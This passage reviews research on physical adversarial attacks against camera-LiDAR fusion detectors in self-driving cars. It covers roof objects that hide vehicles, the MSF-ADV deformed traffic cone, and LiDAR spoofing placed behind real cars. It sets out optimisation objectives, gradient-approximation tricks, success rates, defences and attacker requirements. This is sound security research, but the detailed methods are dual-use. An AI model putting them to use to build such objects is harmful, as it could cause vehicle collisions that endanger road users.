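where $M$ is the object and the two $\lambda$ values set how much the extra terms count. The average is what makes the attack universal. A pattern that hides one particular van in the shade and does nothing elsewhere barely lowers it. The winning object has to work on small cars and large ones, near and far, and in whatever light the recordings happen to contain.

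### The image does most of the work

Tu and colleagues tested on 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH, a larger collection that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded by day in North American cities. They counted each vehicle separately in each frame, so the number of different cars is smaller. A vehicle counted as detected if its IoU with some output box was above 0.7. The attack succeeded if adding the object made the detector miss a vehicle it had otherwise detected. They also counted false detections, meaning boxes that overlapped no detection from before the object was added and had an IoU below 0.3 with every real object.

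| Object optimized through | KITTI: vehicle missed | KITTI: missed or false | XENITH: vehicle missed | XENITH: missed or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random shape and colours) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| LiDAR only | 8.0% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| image only | 26.1% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| both | 32.8% | 34.7% | 43.2% | 49.8% |

The random object is a control, since any bulky object on a roof makes the detector miss a few vehicles. On KITTI, the object optimized through both images and LiDAR hid 27.1 percentage points more vehicles than the random one, and the object optimized through images alone hid 20.4 points more. On XENITH, the differences were 38.1 and 37.7 points, so the LiDAR gradients added only 0.4 points.

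In the "image only" test, Tu and colleagues blocked the gradient from the LiDAR branch but still rendered the object into both sources, as physical consistency requires. The point cloud therefore changed too, depending on how the image gradients reshaped the mesh. The comparison shows which gradients are useful to an attacker, but not what would happen if the LiDAR data stayed clean.

Tu and colleagues blame brittle image features, but the camera may also give an attacker more values to change. An object 1 metre wide and 0.7 metres tall, 20 metres ahead, covers roughly 860 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes nearly 2,600 values. A LiDAR with pulses 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally would hit the same object about 70 times, and each of those points can move only along its ray. Kim and Kaur (2024),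 in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, likewise describe point clouds as less susceptible to attack than images, and the 2024 attack on fusion models in *Fusion Is Not Enough* changes only the camera data.

The evidence that adding a camera made the detector more vulnerable comes mostly from one of the two datasets, XENITH. An earlier attack with a LiDAR-optimized roof object hid 31.9 percent of the vehicles from a LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and 23.8 percent on XENITH. Against MMF, which also uses a camera, a LiDAR-optimized object hid only 8.0 and 9.5 percent, so the camera protected against an attacker who works only through LiDAR. Attacking both sources hid 43.2 percent on XENITH, far more than the earlier attack, but 32.8 percent on KITTI, only slightly more.

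The objects were also much less effective on a dataset they were not optimized on. An object optimized on XENITH caused a miss or a false detection in 18.2 percent of KITTI trials, roughly half the rate of KITTI's own object but more than twice that of a random one. The object optimized on KITTI did so in 16.9 percent of XENITH trials, compared with 49.8 percent for XENITH's own object. Tu and colleagues suspect that differences in image resolution and hardware weakened the transfer.

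### False vehicles far down the road

Some of the false detections appeared far from the object because of how the detector moves image features into 3D.

One pixel can correspond to places at very different distances, such as an object 10 metres ahead and a wall 60 metres ahead. The detector uses LiDAR to tell such places apart, giving each LiDAR point the image features at the pixel it projects to. Pulses that hit the object stop there, while those that just miss it reach the wall and produce points only a few pixels from the object's edge in the image. At a focal length of 700 pixels, three pixels correspond to 4 centimetres at the object and 26 centimetres at the wall. If the pairing of points with pixels is off by three pixels, a piece of the wall gets the image features of the adversarial object, and those features can be strong enough to outweigh the LiDAR features, which contain no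 evidence of a car.

Tu and colleagues give two reasons why the pairing is inexact. First, each image feature deep in a network summarizes a patch of the picture much wider than one pixel, so the object influences features outside its own outline. Second, the camera captures its image in an instant while the LiDAR sweeps continuously, and the projection is correct only for points captured at the same moment as the image. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, a point captured 0.05 seconds earlier is off by half a degree, which is about 6 pixels, or half a metre at the distance of the wall.

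Some designs may spread the error further. *MLOD* (2019) describes a fusion layer that fills a whole bird's-eye-view map with interpolated image features, so one wrong pairing can affect the cells around it. *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022) lists noise and the spread of irrelevant features as a common difficulty of fusion, even when there is no attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) names the projection stage, along with feature alignment and the final decision, as a place where fusion itself creates an opening for attacks.

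False detections were always a smaller effect than missed vehicles, but they were much harder to get rid of. On XENITH, they occurred in 11.8 percent of trials with the fully optimized object and 4.2 percent with a random one. On KITTI, the rates were 4.4 and 2.0 percent.

### Training the detector against the object

Adversarial training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that give a low detection loss even for the worst object the attacker can find:

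$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{M}\ L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x_c(M),\ x_l(M)),\ y\big)\right]$$

where $x_c(M)$ and $x_l(M)$ are the image and point cloud with the object rendered into them. For ordinary image perturbations, the inner maximum takes a few steps of projected gradient descent. For a rendered object it would mean running the whole simulation over and over at every training step, which Tu and colleagues found far too expensive. They kept a single object throughout instead, and updated it five times for each update of the detector.

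In another variant, they added feature denoising to the image branch, using blocks that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the image. They also tried JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image. The table gives the results on XENITH. In it, average precision summarizes detection accuracy on scenes without the object, and a perfect score is 100.

| Defence | Vehicle missed | False detection | Either | Average precision |
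|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% | 84.64 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% | 84.52 |
| adversarial training | 7.83% | 8.29% | 14.97% | 84.16 |
| adversarial training and denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% | 83.97 |

JPEG compression did not reduce the number of missed vehicles. Tu and colleagues suspect that this is because an object that has to work from many positions cannot depend on fine detail. Adversarial training with denoising prevented nearly all of the misses and lowered average precision by less than one point. The object still hid 3.57 percent of vehicles, less than the 5.1 percent that a random object hid from the undefended detector.

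The false detections fell only from 11.77 to 7.53 percent, still well above the random object's 4.2 percent. They occurred in about a quarter of the successful attacks before the defence and in about 70 percent afterwards. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the faulty pairing of pixels and points. Adversarial training can teach the image branch to produce less misleading features, but the features are still attached to the wrong place. They suggest that the fusion step itself must account for 3D geometry, context and the time at which LiDAR measured each point.

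They also warn that adversarial training is specific to the attack used in training and may not protect against others. The 2022 version of *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* reports that adversarial training on a single source often reduces the robustness of a fusion model. Training with the object on the roof avoids this second problem, since each training scene contains matching changes to both sources.

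### The same attack on a cascaded model

MMF was not publicly available, which makes the results hard to check. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar attack on two open-source detectors: the cascaded Frustum PointNet, and EPNet, which fuses image and LiDAR features at several depths of the network.

The two designs need different attack procedures. EPNet is a single differentiable system, so the attack can optimize the object's shape and colours together under one loss. Frustum PointNet has separate image and LiDAR stages, so Abdelfattah and colleagues first optimized the shape to lower the scores that the LiDAR stage gives to points on the car. They then kept the shape fixed and optimized the colours to lower the camera network's confidence that a car was present. Both objects were universal, trained on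 some KITTI scenes and tested on others, with a plain grey sphere as the control.

| Object | Frustum PointNet: cars hidden | EPNet: cars hidden |
|---|---|---|
| plain sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| attack on LiDAR only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| attack on image only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| attack on both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

A single object hid the car beneath it from either detector more than half the time, at similar rates, and the image again contributed most. A sphere with no adversarial design, used as a control, hid nearly a quarter of the cars from Frustum PointNet, so optimization accounts for about 31 percentage points of the success rate there and about 58 for EPNet. Abdelfattah and colleagues attribute the sphere's effect to training. The LiDAR stage of a cascaded model learns from narrow wedges of space that contain little besides a car, so its training data include almost no cars with something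 on top.

"Hidden" is also imprecise for the cascaded model, because its LiDAR stage assumes that every wedge contains an object and always outputs one box per wedge. When Abdelfattah and colleagues accepted boxes with a low IoU, Frustum PointNet still found a large share of the cars. A car that fails the 0.7 threshold after an attack on LiDAR may thus remain on the list of objects with a badly placed box. The image attack is more damaging because it can remove the wedge, so that the LiDAR stage never searches there.

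The two sources interact in EPNet much as they did in the toy detector. Changing the shape of a grey object gained the attack less than half a point over the sphere, but changing shape and colours together gained nearly 15 points over changing colours alone. The damage through LiDAR seems to matter only once changes to the image have used up most of the margin. Some of the 15 points may still come through the camera, because a new shape also changes the image.

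The choice of measure can make these attacks look stronger or weaker. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, a shorter paper on the cascaded model alone, that their object reduced the model's ability to detect a car by nearly 73 percent. That figure is the relative fall in average precision, from 83.6 to 22.7, in scenes of moderate difficulty. It is not the share of cars that disappeared, because average precision also falls when an attack adds false boxes, which Abdelfattah and colleagues think theirs did.

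Both 2021 studies point to the camera as the weaker source, but this does not hold for all newer detectors. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) optimized the colours and shape of a traffic cone so that detectors would miss it, and tested it on recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They then changed the data from one source at a time while the other still showed an ordinary cone, which isolates the sources more cleanly than blocking a gradient does. For BEVFusion, average confidence in the cone fell from 0.44 to 0.37 when only the image changed and to 0.24 when only the LiDAR data changed. For DeepInteraction, another fusion detector, the image had the larger effect, lowering confidence from 0.54 to 0.05, compared with 0.37 for LiDAR. Changing both sources gave the lowest confidence for each detector. An engineer who protects only the camera branch because of the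 2021 results could leave a detector like BEVFusion vulnerable to attacks through LiDAR, its weaker source.

### What anyone has built

Every success rate above comes from a simulation. The two 2021 studies used recordings of real streets and cars, but the roof objects existed only in software. Abdelfattah and colleagues state that they rendered theirs digitally. The attacks are physically realizable in principle, but neither study tested whether such an object would hide a car on a real road.

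The simulated attack could fail with a physical object for several reasons. Tu and colleagues left out transparency, reflective materials and shadows because rendering them would have required much more computation. Printed paint may not match the optimized colours, and a camera's exposure changes with the light. The simulated point clouds also left out how strongly each surface reflects the laser, which many LiDAR datasets record.

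Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, re-examined roof objects for LiDAR alone. They argue that the size limits and smoothness terms both 2021 designs rely on do not adequately capture whether an object is physically feasible. They also list reflectivity as a neglected problem, though they set it to zero in their own tests. As with the grey sphere, a plain object did damage without any optimization. Against one detector on KITTI, a plain sphere reduced average precision by 21.5 percent, compared with only 7.0 percent for an earlier optimized object and about 32 percent for their own improved version. Without a plain object for comparison, researchers can easily attribute to optimization damage that any roof load would cause.

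The simulation itself can produce a similar illusion. Many current detectors combine the latest LiDAR sweep with several earlier ones, so an object inserted into only the latest sweep can be harder to detect even without an attack. When Cui and colleagues inserted an ordinary cone this way, BEVFusion's confidence in it averaged 0.33, compared with 0.44 when they simulated the cone properly in every sweep.

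Cheng and colleagues printed one of their simulated objects, put it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR, and found that the attack still worked. They present this as a small demonstration and exclude physical trials from their formal protocol because such trials are costly and hard to reproduce. The demonstration also used no camera, so it did not test the colours that accounted for most of the attack's effect in 2021. Cui and colleagues leave real camera and LiDAR tests to future work. Cao and colleagues printed an object meant for both sensors, but they relied on its shape alone and placed it on the road.

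## A road object whose shape defeats camera and LiDAR

Cao and colleagues made their printed object with MSF-ADV, a method they published in 2021 (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion). MSF-ADV hides the object itself, unlike the roof objects of the same year, which hide the car beneath them. The method starts with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and bends its surface by a few centimetres until neither the camera network nor the LiDAR network detects the object. A car that relies on those two networks then drives into it.

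To mislead both networks with one object, the attacker needs a change that both sensors pick up. A sticker barely affects the point cloud. False laser signals can fool LiDAR, but nobody had shown that they also fool a camera network. It is also hard to simulate, in a way that gives usable gradients, how a laser looks to a camera from every distance and angle.

Changing an object's shape alters the data from both sensors. The LiDAR points move with the surface. In the camera image, the outline shifts, and surfaces that now tilt differently towards the light look brighter or darker. For an object 7 metres from a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a sideways shift of 2 centimetres moves the outline by 2 pixels. One dent can therefore cause errors in both sources at once, without the attacker having to aim or synchronize anything.

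Cao and colleagues left the object's colours unchanged because painted patterns would make it more conspicuous and harder to print. They add on their project page that colour would probably help the attack little, since shape alone succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. Colour did most of the damage in the results for roof objects, but a roof object has to suppress the detection of a car whose own surface is unchanged. In MSF-ADV, the attacker controls the whole surface of the object to be hidden, and the object is small, which makes it harder for detection networks to find even without an attack.

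### What the optimization lowers

Let $O_0$ be the ordinary object and $O$ the deformed one, with $v_i^0$ and $v_i$ the positions of vertex $i$ of the mesh before and after. MSF-ADV moves only the vertices and solves

$$\min_O\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L_{\text{attack}}(t(O)) + \lambda\, L_r(O, O_0)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_i - v_i^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

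The attack loss $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the detectors' confidence that something stands where the object is. To compute it, the method renders the object into a recorded image and point cloud of the target road, much as in the roof attack, and runs the detectors on the result.

The realizability loss $L_r$ keeps the object printable and above ground:

$$L_r = \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j\|^2 + \beta\left(\min_i z_i - \min_i z_i^0\right)^2$$

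Here $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of vertex $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $z_i$ is its height. If two neighbouring vertices both move 2 centimetres outwards, their movements are equal and the first term is zero. If one moves outwards and the other inwards, the movements differ by 4 centimetres, and the squared penalty is 16. The term compares only movements, so it does not penalise the cone's original edges. The second term discourages shapes that extend below the road surface. In a test on the traffic cone, the smoothness term cut the share of faces that intersect other faces from 89 to 14 percent, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100 percent.

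MSF-ADV computes the average over transformations $t$ (expectation over transformation) by placing the object at random distances ahead of the car, shifting it slightly to one side and turning it by a few degrees. The LiDAR pulses hit different spots on the object as the car approaches. Pulses 0.2 degrees apart land 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres and 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres. A shape tuned to one position could therefore depend on exactly where the pulses land there. In tests at random positions between 5 and 35 metres, objects optimized without these transformations succeeded about 80 percent of the time, and those optimized with them about 96 percent.

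The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the object looking ordinary. Cao and colleagues usually set it to 2 centimetres along each of the three axes, so a vertex can move at most $2\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.46, centimetres. The average movement in their main tests was between 3.25 and 3.46 centimetres. Nearly every vertex had moved as far as the limit allowed, which suggests that the limit, rather than the smoothness term, mainly constrained the attack. With the limit reduced to 1 centimetre, the attack still succeeded 93 percent of the time for the cone, and with half a centimetre it succeeded 76 percent of the time.

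### Restoring the gradient through grid cells

Projected gradient descent requires calculating how the detectors' confidence changes when each vertex moves slightly. For LiDAR, moving a vertex shifts the points on the surface, which changes the grid-cell summaries that the network uses to compute its confidence score. The gradient can't be calculated through all of these steps because the step from points to grid-cell summaries isn't differentiable.

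A simple way to summarize a cell is to count the points inside it. If a point moves by a millimetre within its cell, the count doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. If the point crosses into the next cell, one count drops by 1 and the other rises by 1, and the gradient is undefined at that jump. The optimization therefore can't use the gradient to find points near a cell's edge that are worth pushing across. Apollo and Autoware both use such summaries.

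MSF-ADV replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a point lies in a cell with a number between 0 and 1, which Cao and colleagues call soft point inclusion. For cells one unit wide, a point at $(u, v, w)$ and a cell centred on $(u_m, v_m, w_m)$, it is

$$\text{softPI} = \big(1 - d(u_m, u)\big)\big(1 - d(v_m, v)\big)\big(1 - d(w_m, w)\big)$$

The simplest choice for $d$ is the plain distance along each axis, which gives trilinear interpolation, a standard way to divide a point among the eight nearest cell centres. Cao and colleagues give the example of a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1). It lies in the cell centred on (1, 1, 0), at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 along the axes, so its weight there is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The seven neighbouring cells share the remaining 0.496. Of these, the cell centred on (1, 0, 0) gets the most, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216.

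This version has a gradient everywhere. If the point moves from 0.8 to 0.7 along the first axis, its weight in the true cell falls from 0.504 to 0.441. But the gradient is partly misleading, because the point is still in the cell and the real count is still 1. An object optimized on these blurred counts may fail against the real system, which counts whole points.

The remedy is a steeper function for $d$:

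$$d(u_m, u) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\mu\left(|u_m - u| - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so $d$ is close to 0 for a point well inside the cell and close to 1 for a point well outside. With $\mu = 100$, the example point's weight is about 1 in its true cell and about 0 elsewhere. The weight changes gradually near a boundary, so it still has a useful slope there. A point 0.01 inside a face of the cell has a weight of 0.88, and a point 0.01 outside has a weight of 0.12.

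The attack worked best with a function of intermediate steepness. In a test on 20 scenes, it succeeded every time with $\mu = 100$, but only 75 percent of the time with $\mu = 10$ and 60 percent with $\mu = 1000$. This is probably because a shallow function gives an inaccurate point count, while a very steep one leaves almost every point without a usable gradient.

The other summaries are computed from each point's weight in each cell. A cell's count is the sum of its weights, and its mean height is the average of the points' heights, using the same weights. Cao, Xiao and colleagues had developed both versions for an attack on LiDAR alone in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), and found that the tanh version carried over better to the real system.

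### Why the fusion rules cannot help

The hand-written fusion rules in Apollo and Autoware are not differentiable, so the optimization can't work through them. MSF-ADV bypasses them and minimizes the sum of the two confidences,

$$L_{\text{attack}} = s_l + s_c$$

where $s_l$ is the LiDAR network's confidence in the object and $s_c$ the camera network's. A rule might trust LiDAR whenever the sources disagree, or accept a detection from either of them. Whatever it does, it can only choose among the detections it receives. If the object is on neither list, there is nothing to match or to prioritize.

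An object that both the camera and LiDAR miss defeats the first half of the usual argument for multiple sensors, that at least one source will be right. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when both sensors missed the object, so the true success rate under any particular fusion rule is at least as high as the one they reported.

### Results on recorded roads

Cao and colleagues tested four pairs of networks, combining the LiDAR networks of Apollo 2.5 and Apollo 5.5, the newest version at the time, with the camera networks of Apollo 5.5 and Autoware.AI, which uses YOLOv3, a general image detector. The objects were a traffic cone 1 metre tall, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. For each object, the researchers chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the networks always detected the ordinary version, and placed the object 7 metres ahead, the braking distance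 at 25 miles per hour.

The cone and the bench went undetected by both networks in all 100 scenes for every pair tested. The toy car went undetected in 91 to 97 scenes, probably because cars are so common in the networks' training data that it was harder to hide. It was hidden least often from the two Apollo 5.5 networks and most often from Apollo 2.5 paired with YOLOv3, so the newer software was slightly more robust, though not by enough to matter much.

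Random dents were far less effective than optimized ones. When Cao and colleagues moved the cone's vertices by random amounts, averaging 3.35 centimetres compared with 3.28 for the optimized cone, both networks missed it in only 8 percent of scenes. The randomly dented cone serves as a control, like the plain sphere in the roof-object studies, and the result leaves little doubt that the optimization causes the effect. A genetic algorithm, which tries many shapes and keeps the best without using gradients, reached 9 percent with twice as many candidates.

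These rates are much higher than the 33 to 63 percent of cars that the roof objects hid when the attack used both sources. Part of the difference is probably that the roof objects were universal, whereas MSF-ADV assumes that the attacker has recorded the target road in advance. It also searched about 1,000 candidate shapes for each scene. The transformations make the object work from many positions on that road but do not make it universal across roads.

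Cao and colleagues also tested whether a toy car optimized for one pair of networks fooled the others, and found an average success rate of about 75 percent. With two LiDAR networks and two camera networks, there are 12 possible transfers between pairs, and in 8 of them one of the two networks stays the same, which makes the transfer easier. The average therefore probably overstates how well an object would work against a system with two networks it wasn't optimized for. Cao and colleagues caution that two driving systems are too few for a general conclusion.

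### Printed objects and a simulated drive

The tests described so far all used recorded data with a rendered object. Cao and colleagues added three that come closer to a real attack, though each leaves out a different part of one.

| Test | Detections of the ordinary object | Result with the deformed object |
|---|---|---|
| full-size printed cube, LiDAR only | 84 of 99 frames | missed in 107 of 108 frames |
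| small printed cone, both sources, Apollo 5.5 | 19 of 20 positions | missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| small printed cone, both sources, LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5 | 16 of 20 positions | missed at 17 of 20 positions |
| simulated drive, Apollo 5.0 | no collision in 100 runs | collision in 100 of 100 runs |

For the full-size test, the team printed a deformed 75-centimetre cube and drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around it on a little-used road. The test targeted Apollo 2.5's LiDAR network. All 108 frames come from drives past one cube, so they are far from independent trials. Still, the contrast with the ordinary box is large and agrees with a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which Apollo missed a printed object in all 36 frames but detected a box of the same size in 12 of 18. The team lost access to the car before it could measure camera detection in the same way.

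To test both sources together, the researchers built a small road in the laboratory, with a cone about one seventh of full size, a phone camera and a real LiDAR. They then scaled the LiDAR points up to full size. At this scale, a 2-centimetre deformation shrinks to 3 millimetres, and enlarging the points magnifies any error in the LiDAR's range measurements almost sevenfold. It is fairly impressive that the attack still had an effect under these conditions.

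The short test distance makes the result less relevant to a moving car. The cone stood about 45 centimetres from the sensors, in the area where the networks recognized the ordinary cone best. That corresponds to 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, well inside the 7-metre braking distance. To succeed against a moving car, the attack would have to hide the cone from much farther away. The result with the older LiDAR network again shows only partial transfer, because the camera network stayed the same.

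The simulated drive tested whether the deformed cone could escape detection continuously as the car approached. At 25 miles per hour, a car takes about 2.5 seconds to get from 35 metres away to 7, and a LiDAR scanning ten times per second makes 25 scans in that time. If the cone escaped detection 96 percent of the time, independently in each scan, the car would still detect it about once on average over those 25 scans.

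In the simulation, Apollo 5.0 drove a car at 30 kilometres per hour along a single-lane road with a cone in the middle. This was the newest version the simulator supported, and it used the same perception networks as 5.5. The car stopped every time for the ordinary cone but hit the deformed one every time, and according to the logs, neither network detected the deformed cone in any frame. The runs repeated one scene with slight variations in timing and path, so they are not evidence about 100 different situations. But the deformed cone came from the earlier experiments and had not been optimized for this simulator, so the result is stronger than if the same rendering had been used again.

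*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that representative earlier attacks that hid objects from the camera caused no collisions or traffic violations when tested on a complete driving system.

It is uncertain how well the simulated collisions predict what would happen with a real car. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) offers a rough indication, although it studied sensor faults that might occur in ordinary traffic, not attacks. It simulated these faults in Apollo and then tried to reproduce the resulting safety violations on a physical vehicle, where more than 60 percent recurred. Nobody has reported testing MSF-ADV by placing a full-size object in front of a self-driving car that uses both camera and LiDAR. Cao and colleagues ruled out such a test because of cost and safety.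 Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and named limited real-world testing as a gap across the field.

### Whether people notice the cone

An attacker would want passers-by to ignore the object, since someone who finds it odd might remove it. Cao and colleagues showed images of street scenes to 105 people with driving experience. Each image contained one of four red cones: an ordinary cone, the deformed one, or one of two ordinary cones with visible damage. They asked participants whether the object was a valid traffic cone and in which image it looked most abnormal.

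About 60 percent of participants accepted the ordinary cone as valid, about the same share accepted the deformed one, and fewer accepted the two damaged cones. When participants had to pick the most abnormal shape, they chose the deformed cone least often. Apollo 5.5 detected the ordinary cone and both damaged ones, so worn or broken shapes do not generally prevent detection.

Around 40 percent of the participants rejected even the ordinary cone, which weakens the study. Cao and colleagues suspect that the cone's rendered colour and shading looked out of place in a photograph. If people were reacting mainly to the rendering, they may have overlooked differences in shape that would be obvious on a real cone. The study supports the claim that the deformation isn't glaring, but it doesn't show that the deformation is invisible.

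### Defences that Cao and colleagues tried

Under a fusion rule that accepts a detection from either source, making just one network robust would be enough to stop the attack.

The first group of defences changes the input before it reaches the networks and needs no new training. Cao and colleagues tried lowering the numerical precision of the data, median smoothing (which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood), JPEG compression, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They tested these on the Apollo 5.5 pair and the traffic cone, applying JPEG compression and the autoencoder only to the image. Median smoothing worked best, lowering the attack's success rate from 100 to 66 percent without reducing the detection of ordinary cones. Stronger versions of all four methods eventually made matters worse, because they degraded the data so much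 that the networks missed ordinary cones as well.

Even the 66 percent figure is probably optimistic, because the attack was not optimized with the filter in place. Other researchers have shown that attackers who account for such filters can bypass all four methods.

Cao and colleagues could retrain only YOLOv3, since Baidu had not released Apollo's training data. When they added images of deformed benches to the training set, the attack's success rate fell to 69 percent, and the detector still found every ordinary bench. Adversarial training should be the stronger method because it generates new attacks as the network learns, but it lowered the rate only to 95 percent.

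Adversarial training worked much better in the roof-object study, where it cut missed vehicles from 43 to 8 percent. The gap may come from how each study generated attacks during training. Tu and colleagues kept improving a single object, so the attack stayed strong. Cao and colleagues started from a random shape each time and allowed only two steps of projected gradient descent, because each step required rendering the object and attacking two networks. They suspect that two steps were too few to produce effective objects. If so, the 95 percent reflects a weak training procedure, and it is still unknown how well a thorough one would protect the detector.

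Cao and colleagues also suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs with different views of the same area. They expect this to make the attack harder but not impossible, because an object's shape also affects radar returns, which are interpreted by networks too.

### What the attacker needs, and the emergency brake

MSF-ADV is a white-box attack, so the attacker has to obtain the two networks, which is easy if the system is open source. For a commercial system, Cao and colleagues propose buying or renting a car and reverse-engineering its software, and they cite earlier work that did this with Tesla's Autopilot.

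The attack is much weaker without gradients. The genetic algorithm is in effect a black-box version, because it needs only the networks' outputs. It succeeded in 9 percent of scenes and took about four hours, as the white-box attack did. Cao and colleagues expect it to improve with more running time. The 2019 attack on LiDAR alone lost far less effectiveness without gradients. A search by random variation hid a half-metre object from Apollo 2.0 in 28 of 45 placements, compared with 32 of 45 for the gradient method. The smaller loss may be because that search had only one network to fool and no hard limit on the deformation.

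Cao and colleagues argue that automatic emergency brakes do not remove the threat, although many cars have one, often with its own radar or ultrasonic sensors, that could stop the car even if the main system saw nothing. They cite tests in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes. They add that a car that does stop abruptly may be hit from behind, and that the brake is a backup, so the driving software should not depend on it to make up for the software's errors.

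The last answer is the most convincing. The 60 percent comes from an article about pedestrians, so it is weak evidence of how often such a brake would miss a metre-high cone. A rear-end collision is possible but depends on the traffic. Cao and colleagues also ran their simulation without a separate emergency brake, so the 100 collisions occurred with the main system acting alone. A working backup could lower the rate considerably, but the fault in perception would remain.

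By May 2021, the researchers had notified 31 companies that develop or test autonomous vehicles. Nineteen had replied, and most of those were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

### Later versions and newer detectors

The results therefore apply to Apollo 2.5, 5.0 and 5.5 and to the YOLOv3 network in Autoware.AI, all from 2021 or earlier. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a later version of Apollo or Autoware. Cao and colleagues also did not test learned fusion, although their method covers it in principle because the attacker can directly minimize the confidence of the fused output.

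The closest thing to a later test of MSF-ADV is a version that Cui and colleagues built in 2026 to compare with their own attack on newer bird's-eye-view detectors. They made an important change, optimizing one universal cone for each detector instead of a shape for a particular road. They also identify a difficulty that the 2021 targets did not pose in the same form. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction combine the current LiDAR sweep with nine or ten earlier ones, so they can still detect an object that the current sweep and image conceal. MSF-ADV optimizes against single frames, but an attacker targeting these detectors has to find a shape that also works in the earlier sweeps, each recorded from a slightly different position.

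## False data on which the sensors agree

The attacks on cones and roofs change a real object, but an attacker can also add false data to a scene without changing its objects. LiDAR is vulnerable to this because it can mistake an attacker's light for the reflection of its own pulses and register points where there is nothing. By 2020, researchers had used this technique, called spoofing, to make LiDAR-only detectors report cars on an empty road.

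A camera helps against the simple version of this attack. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated clusters of false points 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car. With 60 points or more, the attack worked consistently against three LiDAR-only detectors. It generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three fusion detectors (the cascaded models Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, and AVOD, which fuses features). A fourth fusion detector, EPNet, was vulnerable, probably because nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

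The false points failed because nothing in the image matched them. Hallyburton and colleagues then put the points where something did.

### In line with a real car

A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead appears in the same place as one 4 metres to the side and 40 metres ahead, 70 pixels from the centre of the image. If a real car is at the nearer position, false LiDAR points at the farther one project onto the car's pixels, so the system may treat them as part of the car.

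The camera's lines of sight through the edges of the car's image enclose a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum, which is also the region that a cascaded model searches. The frustum attack puts false points inside this region, in front of or behind the real car. The attacker needs to know roughly where the car is, but does not need to tamper with the camera or know anything about the networks.

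The wedge widens with distance, so an attacker can place the false points less precisely. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres from the camera, the wedge behind it is 3.6 metres wide at 40 metres. Earlier attacks arranged the false points in the outline of a car, but Hallyburton and colleagues found that a random cluster worked about as well.

In one recorded scene, a real car 25 metres ahead had 238 LiDAR points on it. Adding 20 false points about 7 metres behind it made Frustum PointNet place the car there instead. Frustum PointNet outputs one box per wedge, so the false detection replaced the true one. The planner therefore receives an obstacle on empty road and no obstacle where the car is.

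The image still contains evidence against the false position. An object that covers 63 pixels from 40 metres away would have to be 3.6 metres wide, which is wider than a lorry. The tyres also appear too low in the image. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, they should be about 26 pixels below the horizon at 40 metres, but they are about 53 pixels below it because the car is really at 20 metres. Smaller shifts are harder to detect this way. If the false points move the car from 20 to 27 metres, its implied width is 2.4 metres, which is normal for a lorry.

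None of this helps unless the system makes the comparison, and Frustum PointNet has no separate check of the distance against the car's size in the image. The LiDAR data were also inconsistent, because they still contained the 238 original points alongside the 20 false ones. Hallyburton and colleagues did not establish why the network relied on the false points, but they suggest that it may have overfitted to its training data or that the empty space behind objects is a general weakness.

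### How often it works

In the main experiment, Hallyburton and colleagues tested the three LiDAR-only detectors and the four fusion models on scenes from KITTI. For each car that a detector found when there was no attack, they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and the points' position from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. This produced more than 75 million simulated attacks.

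A car counted as attackable if at least one combination created a false detection near the points. At distances of 15 to 40 metres, nearly 100 percent of cars were attackable for every detector, and this held up to 60 metres for all but Frustum ConvNet. Making the real car disappear was harder. At 35 metres, a suitable choice of points hid about half of the cars from every detector except EPNet.

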